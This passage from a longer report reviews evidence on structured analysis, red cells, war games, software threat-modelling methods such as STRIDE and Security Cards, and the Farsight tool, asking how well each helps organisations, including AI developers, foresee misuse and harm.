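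There is little evidence that ACH helps groups. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person student groups, all of which used a shared version of the method. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison groups working without ACH, so it cannot show whether the method reduced the bias.

ACH could plausibly widen the range of hypotheses, because its first step tells people to list them all before judging any. Most of the experiments could not test this because they supplied the hypotheses. One experiment with 27 junior engineers did count them, and people using ACH did not consistently come up with more than people using two other techniques. Dhami and colleagues mention a more hopeful result from a study of 20 students, which tested a modified version of ACH that prompts users to state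 their assumptions and answer critical questions. Students who used it searched more completely than those who used standard ACH. If that result holds up, the improvement comes from the prompts rather than the ACH table.

### Investigating suspected misuse

ACH suits a developer best when something odd has already happened and there are a few possible explanations. Comparing each clue with every explanation is sensible, and the experiments give no reason to stop doing that, only reasons to drop the count. Staff could instead estimate how probable each clue would be under each explanation, as in the invented example, and apply Bayes' rule. If they don't trust their figures enough for that, they could use the table to organise the discussion and then average their separate estimates.

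The check in step 6 is especially useful for misuse, because the people under suspicion may be trying to look innocent. In the example, the case for research depends almost entirely on the replies to the email, because staff thought fraudsters would send such replies only 10% of the time. Fraudsters who expected the email might prepare a convincing answer. If fraudsters would send such replies 50% of the time, the probability of research would fall from 78% to about 42%. That would give staff good reason to seek evidence that is harder to fake, such as confirmation from the university that the study exists.

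None of this helps if the right explanation is missing. Suppose the new users are a political group flooding a public consultation with invented letters, but the table lists only researchers and ordinary fraudsters. One of those two explanations would still look more likely in the table, and Bayes' rule would still divide 100% of the probability between them. If every clue seems improbable under every listed explanation, staff should suspect that they have left one out. But the clues may fit a wrong explanation fairly well, and then the table won't show that the right one is missing.

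Adding a column for "something else" is only a partial remedy. It reminds people that the list may be incomplete and stops them from dividing the full 100% probability among the listed explanations. But they can't estimate how probable a late-night request would be under an explanation that nobody has described.

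## Have red cells foreseen what insiders missed?

Someone who doesn't share a team's assumptions may be able to supply the right explanation when it is missing from the team's list. That is one reason organisations set up red cells, which have their own staff, time to study a question and sometimes access to secrets.

Governments have used red cells for decades, but the evidence on them is mostly case histories. In several, a red cell foresaw a danger that its organisation had dismissed, though the warning rarely changed what the organisation did.

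### How to set one up

An AI company that wants a red cell to work out who might misuse its voice-cloning product has to decide what the group may examine, who belongs to it, what it can see and who will respond to its findings. Much of the published advice on such decisions comes from the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The Board, which advises the US defence secretary, uses "red team" broadly to include devil's advocates, independent advisers and people who play the enemy.

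The group needs a clear mandate. Members of the Board's task force who had served on red teams recalled that they were seldom told exactly what they were meant to achieve. The CIA's Red Cell chooses its own subjects, as Zenko explained in a talk about his book. It also doesn't have to clear its papers with the agency's other offices, which might edit them back towards the official view.

The best red cell members aren't always the leading experts. In 1992 an earlier task force worried that specialists in missile defence were neglecting simple countermeasures. The programme began recruiting teams of about six young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees. It gave them no classified information about US defences and asked them to design ways to defeat those defences, and often to build the devices from commercial parts. Several of the devices reached flight tests. An AI company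 could copy this by recruiting people who, like most scammers, know only what the public knows about its product.

Deciding how close a red cell should be to the people it challenges is harder. The Defense Science Board describes a trade-off between independence and interaction. Members who work too closely with a project may start guessing what its managers want to hear, while those who stay too far away become "just another sideline critic". Some missile-defence teams had little contact with the system's designers, and their work had little effect on the programme.

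The US Navy seems to have found a workable balance in a programme that has looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy could threaten its missile submarines. The programme's staff have stable funding and detailed knowledge of the submarines, and they answer to a senior official who is outside the submarine programme but can order changes. The Board considers it a success. But the staff judge threats by what is physically and operationally possible, not by an enemy's culture or motives, and motives are a large part of what AI developers find hard to imagine.

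Finally, someone with authority has to want the red team's findings. Zenko calls this "boss's buy-in" and considers it the most important practice. Without it, he argues, a red team won't get the access or money it needs, and the exercise becomes a formality.

### What the case histories leave out

The Board's report includes four historical successes and two failures, all chosen after the outcomes were known. One success is President Kennedy's decision during the Cuban missile crisis to have two advisers draft an alternative letter to the Soviet leader. This was a sensible way to get a second option, but few people would call the two advisers a red cell. With a definition this loose, almost any useful disagreement can count as a success for red-teaming.

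Zenko's research was far more extensive, with 17 case studies and more than 200 interviews. But his cases are not a random sample either, and many red cells work in secret. Organisations have reason to publicise their successes, and after a disaster investigators look for warnings that somebody ignored. A red cell that overlooked the same threat as everyone else is less likely to be written about. A warning that leads to effective precautions may also go unrecorded, because the attack never happens. Case histories can therefore show that red cells sometimes foresee what insiders miss, but not how often.

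### The American proposal of 1973

On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, accepted that the agencies' main problem had been interpretation, not a lack of facts. He wanted their work to include "an automatic challenge" to consensus.

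His staff spent about a year on the idea. They tried a devil's advocate three times and interviewed current and former managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent. The managers thought analysts should settle disagreements among themselves while drafting a report, and many reports had deadlines too short for a formal challenge. They worried that someone assigned to disagree would take increasingly extreme positions. They also doubted that an artificial second opinion would help decision-makers. One official asked whether the agencies should "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it".

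The staff's options ranged from appointing an occasional critic to creating a large new office. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to affect their work. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, one of Colby's deputies, suggested a compromise in which the agencies would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate only for reports that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous to get wrong. There is no known record that Colby acted on the suggestion.

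The proposal failed before anyone could learn whether a permanent advocate would foresee more. Its history does show the risk of letting the people who would be challenged design the challenge. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting a product team decide how much scrutiny its own release gets.

Bringing in outsiders creates a different risk, because they may have firm views of their own. In 1976 US intelligence agencies let three outside teams re-examine the evidence on Soviet forces and aims. The teams on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively and without publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Its members had firm views, and they produced a long polemic against the agencies' analysts, which soon leaked.

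### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel responded to the 1973 war by creating a permanent devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence directorate. The unit has made at least one precise and correct assessment. *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, reports that the unit argued, against naval intelligence, that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles capable of hitting ships. During the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile struck an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence had denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. The article cites this as an example of the unit's impact, but the warning did not protect the ship.

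According to the Israeli think tank ICGS, the unit also drafted a scenario in 2017 in which Hamas broke through the Gaza border fence and captured five Israeli communities and military posts, six years before Hamas invaded on 7 October 2023. Others in military intelligence were sceptical, arguing that even if Hamas had such plans, it neither intended nor was prepared to carry them out. ICGS doesn't give a source for the episode.

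In September 2023 the head of the unit warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He sent written warnings on 21 and 26 September, spoke at a conference on the 26th, and made his case to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes him as saying that both written warnings reached all the decision-makers in the army and the government. Also on the 27th, other military intelligence officials told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that Hamas did not want an escalation, according to a document reported by The Jerusalem Post.

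The unit's head was right that Hamas would act soon. He expected this because he thought Hamas felt threatened by progress in talks between Israel and Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. But he doesn't seem to have foreseen the scale of the attack. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a later interview in which he said he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* (JNS) reports the army's own finding that about 5,500 attackers crossed into Israel through 114 breaches in the fence.

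The most specific warnings came from junior insiders. A sergeant in signals intelligence saw that Hamas fighters had practised an invasion plan and told senior officers that the fighters could carry it out when ordered. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers watching the border reported people with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. One commander threatened to court-martial a soldier if she kept talking about such "nonsense".

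These insiders had the evidence but little influence. The devil's advocate unit had the access to leaders that they lacked, but its warning failed too. By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have persuaded leaders who were sure that Hamas wanted quiet. Hanauer and Connell found no request from anyone senior for an analysis questioning this belief until the early hours of 7 October.

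*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' worldviews and political priorities help explain which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore. Israel's leaders had given Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank higher priority than Gaza, so the army had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. To accept the warning, the leaders would have had to reconsider those decisions as well as their opinion of Hamas. An AI company that has announced a launch date may be similarly reluctant to believe a misuse scenario that would delay the launch.

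### Airport tests and war games

The leaders of the US Federal Aviation Administration also ignored a warning from the team that covertly tested airport security before September 2001. But these tests could only show how someone might get through security, not what that person would do next. The episode is therefore better evidence that the agency neglected a known weakness than that the testers foresaw the attacks of 11 September.

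Such weaknesses persisted after the attacks. In his talk, Zenko described a later round of tests at US airports in which Department of Homeland Security staff tried to smuggle banned weapons or explosives through checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, although they were office workers, not trained infiltrators. Fixing the weakness was evidently much harder than finding it, which took little imagination.

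War games let people respond to a thinking opponent, provided the organisers let the opponent's victories stand. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the US military tested new ways of fighting against a simulated enemy force under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. His opening attack sank much of the simulated American fleet, but the organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise.

The Defense Science Board concluded that the game was "more demonstration than experiment". The organisers had promised the enemy side some freedom to act, but then controlled events so that it had none. Staff from the command that ran the game told the Board that red teams should start earlier, before an organisation has put so much money into an idea that people's egos and careers depend on it.

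Japanese officers had a similar experience in May 1942, when they war-gamed their plan to attack Midway, a US-held atoll in the Pacific. The presiding admiral set aside umpires' rulings that hurt the Japanese side. Someone asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank, and the answer was vague. Nobody prepared for this, and it happened in the battle. Many officers thought the plan underestimated the enemy but kept quiet.

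In both games, someone exposed a serious weakness and the people in charge refused to learn from it. This supports the idea that imagining an opponent can reveal what planners have missed. But neither game had a comparison group that studied the same plan without an opponent, so it's unclear how much playing the enemy contributed. The officer who asked about the American carriers may have been good at spotting gaps anyway.

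### The CIA Red Cell and the bin Laden raid

The CIA's Red Cell seems to have succeeded in getting leaders' attention. Zenko interviewed CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries, and reports that "everybody loves it" because its papers make them think differently.

That is evidence that senior officials read the papers, but it doesn't show that they are right. One from February 2010 was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". Another, a month later, was about how to keep Western Europeans supporting the war in Afghanistan. Such papers describe possibilities without necessarily predicting them, so their accuracy is hard to score. A popular red cell also does not guarantee that an organisation will question its most important beliefs. US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes,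 even though the cell had existed for more than a year before the invasion in March 2003.

Zenko counts the Red Cell's work before the bin Laden raid among the successes of red-teaming. By 2011 intelligence officials suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and several groups independently estimated the probability. President Barack Obama ordered the raid, and US forces found and killed bin Laden there.

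The officials tracking bin Laden already had the right hypothesis, so the Red Cell did not reveal a possibility they had overlooked. The independent reviews tested how confident the officials should be. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the reviewers judged this well. If one group had put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at 40% and another at 80%, the raid would have made the second look better, but both figures could have been reasonable given the evidence. The reviews may still have helped by giving the president a fairer idea of how uncertain his advisers were.

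This suggests that an AI company could also use a red cell to examine a single high-stakes belief, such as "criminals have no practical use for this feature". Each member would separately estimate how likely the belief is to be true. The company would need many such estimates to tell whether the red cell was well calibrated.

### A failure of imagination or of response?

These cases seem to show that red cells fail mainly because organisations don't act on what they find. The Defense Science Board lists seven typical causes of failure. Three concern the team's relationship with the people who should use its work. The team may be too far from decision-makers, have too little contact with the people it challenges, or lose their trust by leaking its findings. Two concern the quality of the team's thinking. It may imagine an enemy much like itself, or lack the skill or resources to pose an interesting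 challenge. The remaining two, taking the task too lightly and telling the sponsor what it wants to hear, could harm both the team's thinking and the organisation's response.

The list reflects the task force's experience, and the Board did not count how often each problem occurred. The young engineers in its example completed more than a dozen projects and showed that simple countermeasures could be built, but the Board still could not tell whether the missile-defence programme had changed much as a result.

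Some failures were also failures of imagination. According to the Board, the Japanese planners of the attack on Pearl Harbor concentrated on battleships and never properly considered the fuel depots and repair yards, whose loss would have delayed the American recovery longer. In 2025 Israeli intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main failure before October 2023 was that the army, the security service and the government never considered a mass invasion. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2017 scenario, and it conveniently spreads the blame across all three. But the sources may mean that nobody in authority treated an invasion as a real possibility, which is consistent with leaders having heard the idea and dismissed it.

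These cases suggest that foreseeing a threat is often not enough, even when the warning reaches the right people. But historians can find only the warnings that someone wrote down, so the famous cases overstate how often a red cell had the answer. They therefore don't show that failing to imagine a threat is a smaller problem than ignoring a warning.

Leaders also ignore warnings for different reasons. Israeli officers considered the 2017 scenario but thought it implausible, and a leader in that position needs better evidence. The aviation agency's leaders already had test results but lacked the will to make repairs. Zenko gives an example of how a team can overcome disbelief. Military commands used to dismiss break-ins by National Security Agency hackers, arguing that ordinary attackers could never match them. So the hackers began using malicious software that anyone could buy online, and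 took screenshots to prove it.

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) proposes training all analysts in structured techniques instead of depending on a few official contrarians. That would make it harder for leaders to dismiss a concern because it came from someone whose job is to doubt. However, the experiments on devil's advocacy and ACH give little reason to expect training alone to make analysts more accurate. Training also wouldn't have helped the Israeli sergeant, who had already reached the right conclusion and needed a superior to take it seriously.

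### The red cell that warns of everything

A sceptic could reply that a group whose job is to disagree will eventually be right. Israel and Hamas had already fought in 2008–09, 2014, 2019 and 2021, so predicting in 2023 that another confrontation would come "soon" was not remarkable. When Colby's staff proposed an official devil's advocate, the senior intelligence officer George Carver argued that majorities are sometimes wrong, but it is rash to assume that they always are.

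The objection is sound, though limited, because a red cell's successes mean little unless we also know how often it raised false alarms. Suppose attacks occur in 4 of 100 months and we compare two hypothetical red cells.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Months in which it warns of an attack | 100 | 10 |
| Attacks it warns of | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Warnings followed by an attack | 4% | 20% |

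Cell A never misses an attack, but its warnings are worthless because an attack is no more likely than average in a month with a warning. Cell B misses half the attacks, but an attack is five times more likely than average in a month when it issues a warning. If a month of precautions costs *c* and stopping an attack is worth *v*, acting on Cell B's warnings is worthwhile when *v* is more than 5*c*. Acting on Cell A's warnings means taking precautions every month, which is worthwhile only when *v* is more than 25*c*.

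Even Cell B's record could be luck. Someone who picked ten months at random would catch at least two of the four attacks about 5% of the time. A red cell that deals with wars may need decades to prove itself, and by then its members and methods will have changed.

Accounts of the Israeli unit describe its correct warnings but omit the number of false alarms, so we can't tell which cell it resembles. Also, if the unit must argue against the prevailing view, leaders learn nothing from its disagreement alone, because they would hear the same argument whether or not its head was worried. His four warnings in a week suggest that he was, but a busy general could easily have mistaken them for routine.

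INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book about the unit. The book argues that the unit should be judged by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, not by whether its own assessments prove correct. It also reports that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person in charge of it. A critic who improves other people's work is valuable, but judging the unit by the competition it encourages is too forgiving unless someone checks that the work did improve. Otherwise the unit could be wrong every time, change nobody's mind and still claim to have stimulated debate.

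A red cell can make its warnings more informative by estimating how likely an event is by a given date and stating what signs should appear first. Hanauer and Connell note that US intelligence agencies attach percentages to their terms for likelihood, so "very likely" means roughly 80%. They think the Israeli warnings were easier for senior officers to dismiss because their wording varied. Giving most scenarios a low probability and a few a high one also shows leaders which warnings the red cell takes most seriously.

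AI developers have more chances than armies to check a red cell's forecasts. A large-scale war may come once in a decade, but in less than two years OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. A red cell that forecasts common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and spam, could therefore build a record of hits and false alarms fairly quickly. It would have no such record for rare and catastrophic misuse, and success at predicting spam might not carry over. For those scenarios, leaders would still have to judge a warning by its reasons and decide whether a precaution is worth taking even if the warning is probably wrong.

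## Which methods find the most threats to software?

Researchers in software security can test these methods within weeks, while a red cell that studies wars may need decades to build a track record. The researchers give several teams the same description of a system, ask each team to imagine who might attack it and how, and compare the teams' lists with one that experts drew up. They can then measure coverage (the share of the experts' threats that a team finds) and precision (the share of a team's threats that are valid).

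The task is also closer to foreseeing AI misuse than choosing a job candidate or planning a torpedo upgrade is, because people have to imagine an opponent who means harm. An important difference is that threat modelling for software mostly concerns people who attack a system, for example by stealing its data. Someone who misuses an AI system may be a paying customer for whom it works as designed.

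### Three ways to start

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft adopted it in 2002. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) calls it the most mature method available. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be another user or program), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access that the system should refuse). A team draws a diagram of how data move through the system and then checks each part against the categories that apply to it, which for a database are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A catalogue lists specific threats to consider for each combination of part and category.

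Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is a deck of 42 cards that prompts discussion. Nine cards cover harm to people, 13 the attacker's motives, 11 the attacker's resources and nine the attacker's methods. The motives include money, politics, and curiosity or boredom. Participants sort each group of cards by how relevant and risky they are for the system and discuss why.

Researchers at DePaul University developed Persona non Grata, which borrows from product design. Designers often write "personas", descriptions of imaginary users such as a retired accountant who likes technology only when it doesn't get in his way. A team using the method instead imagines an unwelcome user, and decides what this person wants, what they can do, and how they might misuse the system to get it. In *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, Cleland-Huang (2014) worries that when the need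 for protection seems obvious, people often do only a cursory analysis and write generic security requirements.

One teaching example is "Mike", a contractor who installed equipment for a town's sewage system and wants revenge because the town later turned him down for a job. The character is based on a real case in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. A diagram of the sewage system would not show that a former contractor held a grudge.

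The voice-cloning product from the discussion of premortems shows how the three methods differ:

| Method | Starts from | A question the team might ask |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A part of the system | Could an outsider copy the recordings in our database? |
| Security Cards | A harm, motive, resource or method | How could someone who wants revenge use this to damage a relationship? |
| Persona non Grata | An invented person | What would a former call-centre worker with heavy debts do with this? |

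STRIDE's categories describe ways of breaking a system's protections. A customer can pay for an account and clone a relative's voice without breaking any protections. The "spoofing" category covers impersonating a user or program within the system, so a team would have to stretch it to include this case. The other two methods start with people, so they should adapt to misuse more easily.

### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

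The Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the three methods in 2015 and 2016. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports that more than 250 people took part, including beginners, practitioners who had returned to study, and professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The main measure was how many threat types the teams found from the set that professionals identified.

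The table combines Mead's results with those in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*.

| | STRIDE | Security Cards | Persona non Grata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Threat types found | Depended on the team's background and experience | Almost all, across the teams | Only a subset |
| False positives | Not many | Many | Fewer |
| Consistency between teams | Low | Low | Highest |

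No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

The cards uncovered almost every type of threat, even though teams missed most of them, because different teams found different threats. Suppose there are 20 threats and each team has a 30% chance of finding each one. A typical team finds six, but 23 teams working independently will almost certainly find all 20 together. An AI company that holds one session with the cards should expect a result like a single team's.

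The cards also had an advantage because more teams used them. If each team has a 5% chance of noticing an unusual threat, the chance that at least one team notices it is 69% with 23 teams and 49% with 13. The number of teams could therefore explain some of the cards' lead over STRIDE in the range of threats found. It can't explain the cards' many false positives or the consistency of the persona teams.

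Consistency helps a manager predict what a session will produce, but it is less useful for finding overlooked threats, because a second session adds little if every team imagines the same few adversaries. A second team using the cards is likely to add a good deal, though someone has to sort through its false leads too.

STRIDE's low consistency is more surprising, since a checklist should make the results depend less on who fills it in. The Institute's researchers thought STRIDE was better suited to a later stage of development, when a team can draw a detailed diagram of the system. The comparison may have been a little unfair to STRIDE for that reason.

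### Combining people and methods

If teams miss different threats, combining their work should help. In 2016 and 2017 the Institute's researchers tried this with 108 students in two introductory security courses. Teams of three or four invented personae non gratae who might attack a group of drones. The researchers then used machine learning and diagrams to group the attacks by target, merge them into new personas and check for repetition.

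The students imagined an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, a famous hacker who wanted recognition and an angry activist, all of whom attacked the drone that led the group. Different motives therefore did not guarantee different targets. In *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (2017), Spears, Mead and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Mead acknowledges that the researchers presented only one merged example and did not evaluate it quantitatively, so we can't tell from the study how much coverage improved.

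The Institute also combined the methods themselves. As Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017), in *Security Engineering*, explain, the idea was to "cast the net wide" with the cards and then use personas to weed out poor ideas. The resulting procedure has five steps:

1. Agree on what the system is for and what needs protection.
2. Brainstorm with the cards, in a group that includes users or buyers, engineers and security experts. Keep ideas that seem unlikely or illogical.
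3. Remove personas who are improbable or have no realistic means of attack, and describe how the others would misuse the system.
4. Record each threat's actor, purpose, target, action, result and severity.
5. Carry out a formal risk assessment.

The third step could undo much of the second. A team includes unlikely ideas in the second step because its judgment of what is likely may be wrong, but it then uses the same judgment to remove them in the third. Horowitz and colleagues suggested checking for this by comparing the discarded ideas with a reference set and counting how many were real threats. They did not do this in their worked example, about drones carrying emergency supplies to flood victims. Four personas remained: a hacker, a pilot, a pirate who captures drones as they land, and someone who takes drones apart to alter them.

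In the same example, the researchers rated the drone's designer "high" for how much they would contribute to the brainstorm, but a local government official "low", because the official couldn't provide technical information about the drone. Yet an official might know which local groups would want the relief effort to fail. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by inviting only people who understand the model.

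There is still little evidence that the hybrid works better than the methods it combines. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, call the results of the first study of the hybrid inconclusive. The Institute later used the method on a real, medium-sized project, whose managers adapted it to their interests. Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, says that no general conclusions could be drawn from that case.

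### How much a checklist misses

The most detailed figures come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. The students used STRIDE to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a version without security controls. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with some controls.

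| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Valid threats found per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Coverage | 36% | 31% |

On average, most of the threats a team reported were valid, but the team missed about two-thirds of those it should have found. In the first two years, the best team found 53 threats and missed two, while the worst found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more threats.

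The reference set makes this result harder to interpret. Two security experts built it by going through STRIDE's catalogue and selecting the threats that applied to the system. The students had the same catalogue, so they could have found the threats they missed without imagining anything new. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the students. A threat also had to match a catalogue entry to count as valid, so a student who thought of a real threat outside the catalogue would have scored lower on precision. The study is good evidence that people fail to finish long checklists, but it can't show whether a checklist helps anyone think of threats that aren't on it.

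The students apparently didn't realise how much they had missed. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to find more threats. A method's popularity with users is therefore a poor guide to whether it works. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025) reports that people with limited technical knowledge can successfully use two diagram-based methods and consider them broadly acceptable, but this doesn't mean they would find most of the threats.

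The third year produced a more hopeful result, when the students wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams neglected how the system would confirm users' identities, although their instructions told them to cover it. Scandariato and colleagues describe a "very idealistic attitude" in which the students didn't consider that someone might exploit the system's ordinary functions. After the STRIDE analysis, the teams thought about scammers who might imitate the publisher, and some proposed watching for suspicious logins.

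The structured technique may have corrected the blind spot of well-meaning developers, but the students had also spent much more time with the system by then. No group took a second look without STRIDE, so the study can't separate the two effects. Scandariato and colleagues call their observations preliminary because they studied so few teams.

### Changing the details of the method

Researchers have also compared two versions of STRIDE, one in which the analyst checks each element of the diagram separately and one in which the analyst checks each interaction between elements. A 2018 experiment found no significant difference in precision or in valid threats per hour, though the versions differed in coverage. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 master's students and a home monitoring system, and again found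 no significant difference in precision or speed.

Mbaka and Tuma also could not show that the versions were equivalent. The results were too uncertain to rule out a difference large enough to matter, so a company still has little basis for choosing between them. In this replication, students who used the interaction version did slightly better, by a margin that could be due to chance, although the textbook advice is that this version suits experts because it is more complicated. Mbaka and Tuma did not set out to measure coverage, which matters most to anyone worried about overlooked threats.

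Apparent differences between methods can also disappear when an experiment is repeated. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which students identified threats better with a visual method than with a textual one. When the researchers repeated it, the two methods produced threats of equivalent quality. This is a reason not to treat the Institute's ranking of its three methods as settled.

Some comparisons also count threats without checking them. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 students that tested attack trees, diagrams that start with an attacker's goal and branch into ways of achieving it. Students who used them listed more threats than students who used written descriptions of misuse, but the researchers did not assess whether the threats were correct. The 1989 study behind the premortem has the same weakness.

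### Language models and threat modelling

A language model can work through a long catalogue without fatigue and take on as many personas as a team likes. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tests whether language models can sort threats reliably. The researchers gave eight models descriptions of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each, using 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

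Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable. Models with extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity texts did not consistently beat general ones. Some answers used categories that don't exist in STRIDE or gave explanations that contradicted the chosen category, and others were empty. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also cite an earlier test of commercial models, which sometimes misread whose point of view a threat concerned and had difficulty identifying secondary threats.

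The trial used relatively small, openly available models, so we can't infer from it how well the leading models of 2026 would do. It also covered only six threats, though this let the researchers check every answer by hand. More importantly, the models only had to classify threats that somebody else had found. How well a model applies STRIDE's labels may not predict whether it can identify misuses that a team has missed.

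Researchers could test whether a model can find threats by giving it the same system description as human teams and scoring its list the same way. They would need a system whose expert list of threats had not been published. Otherwise the model might repeat threats from its training data, and its coverage would look better than it would be for a new product.

### Scoring what the experts missed

In the Institute's comparison, teams using some methods reported many threat types that were not on the professionals' list. Mead comments that these "may be false positives or just unusual". Which they are could change the verdict on the cards, which are meant to prompt unusual ideas. Suppose a team lists 20 threats, eight of which are among the professionals' 25. Its precision is 40% and its coverage is 32%. If four of the other 12 are real threats that the professionals overlooked, precision rises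 to 60% and coverage to 41% (12 of 29). It would be fairer to have a separate group of experts judge each unmatched threat without knowing which method produced it.

Neither the Institute nor Scandariato and colleagues included teams that were just given the system description and asked to list threats. The studies can therefore show how the methods differ, but not how much any of them adds beyond a direct question like the one Collaborations Pharmaceuticals received.

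The participants and systems studied also limit how far these findings apply to AI. Many participants were students, who may tire of a catalogue sooner than professionals would, and they usually knew the system only from documents. AI developers know their own products much better, though that may not help them imagine what a fraudster wants. The systems were few and fairly specialised, and people can use a general-purpose chatbot in far more ways than a drone or a newspaper website.

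It may help to imagine the victims as well as the attacker. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues (2023) developed a threat modelling lesson about marginalised and vulnerable groups, and found that it made computer security students more likely to consider unique threats. This could be particularly useful for misuse, because the person harmed may never have used the product. For example, a diagram of a voice-cloning system doesn't include the grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice. A team could start with her and work back to who might call, what they would want, and what the product would let them do.

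## Do such methods help people who build AI anticipate harm?

Many participants in the security experiments were students examining someone else's system. Researchers have run a few similar tests with people who build or study AI applications. Showing them past incidents, or harms written by a language model, usually led them to list more harms. It is less clear that they got better at foreseeing misuse, because the tools tested cover every kind of harm, from biased hiring software to lost jobs, and none of the experiments compared people's lists with what later happened.

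### An experiment with Farsight

Farsight works inside the software people use to write prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into, say, a translator or a tutor. It compares a prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and shows the most similar ones. A language model also generates possible uses of the application, with a harm for each, grouped into intended uses, high-stakes uses such as medicine or law, and misuse. In the full version, users can open a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and then to harms, and can edit every entry. Farsight Lite leaves out the diagram.

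*Farsight* describes an experiment with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Everyone first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email-shortening tool might cause. They then examined a detector of toxic text. Fourteen people used Farsight for this, 14 used Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with a list of 20 harm categories. Finally, everyone listed harms for an article-summarising tool without any aid.

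| Aid used in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Participants who used either version of Farsight therefore seem to have learned something they could apply without it. The researchers tested whether each group improved on its own first attempt. They didn't test whether the Farsight groups improved more than the group with the guide, but the gap between them is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The guide may have been a weak comparison, because the researchers suspect it tired some users. Farsight Lite did at least as well as the full version, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the diagram.

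Twenty-eight participants also used a second aid to list harms from a maths tutor. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This comparison overstates Farsight's benefit, because people could add a harm to their list just by accepting one the model had written.

To check quality, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the 989 harms from all the tasks for likelihood and severity. Three raters scored each harm without knowing which aid had produced it, though four of the seven had co-written the paper. The average ratings did not change significantly, which suggests the extra harms were about as likely and severe as the others.

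However, the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Ratings this noisy could easily have hidden a real fall in quality. Anyone who asks experts to score misuse scenarios may have the same problem.

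### How much of the gain was about misuse?

Most participants began by considering how the feature might fail, for example by producing a wrong summary. After using either version of Farsight, more of them deliberately considered scammers, hackers and other people with bad intentions, and the increase was larger than with the guide. But the totals don't separate misuse from errors and bias, so we can't tell how many of the two or three extra harms involved deliberate misuse. The applications were exercises, so the lists can't be checked against later events.

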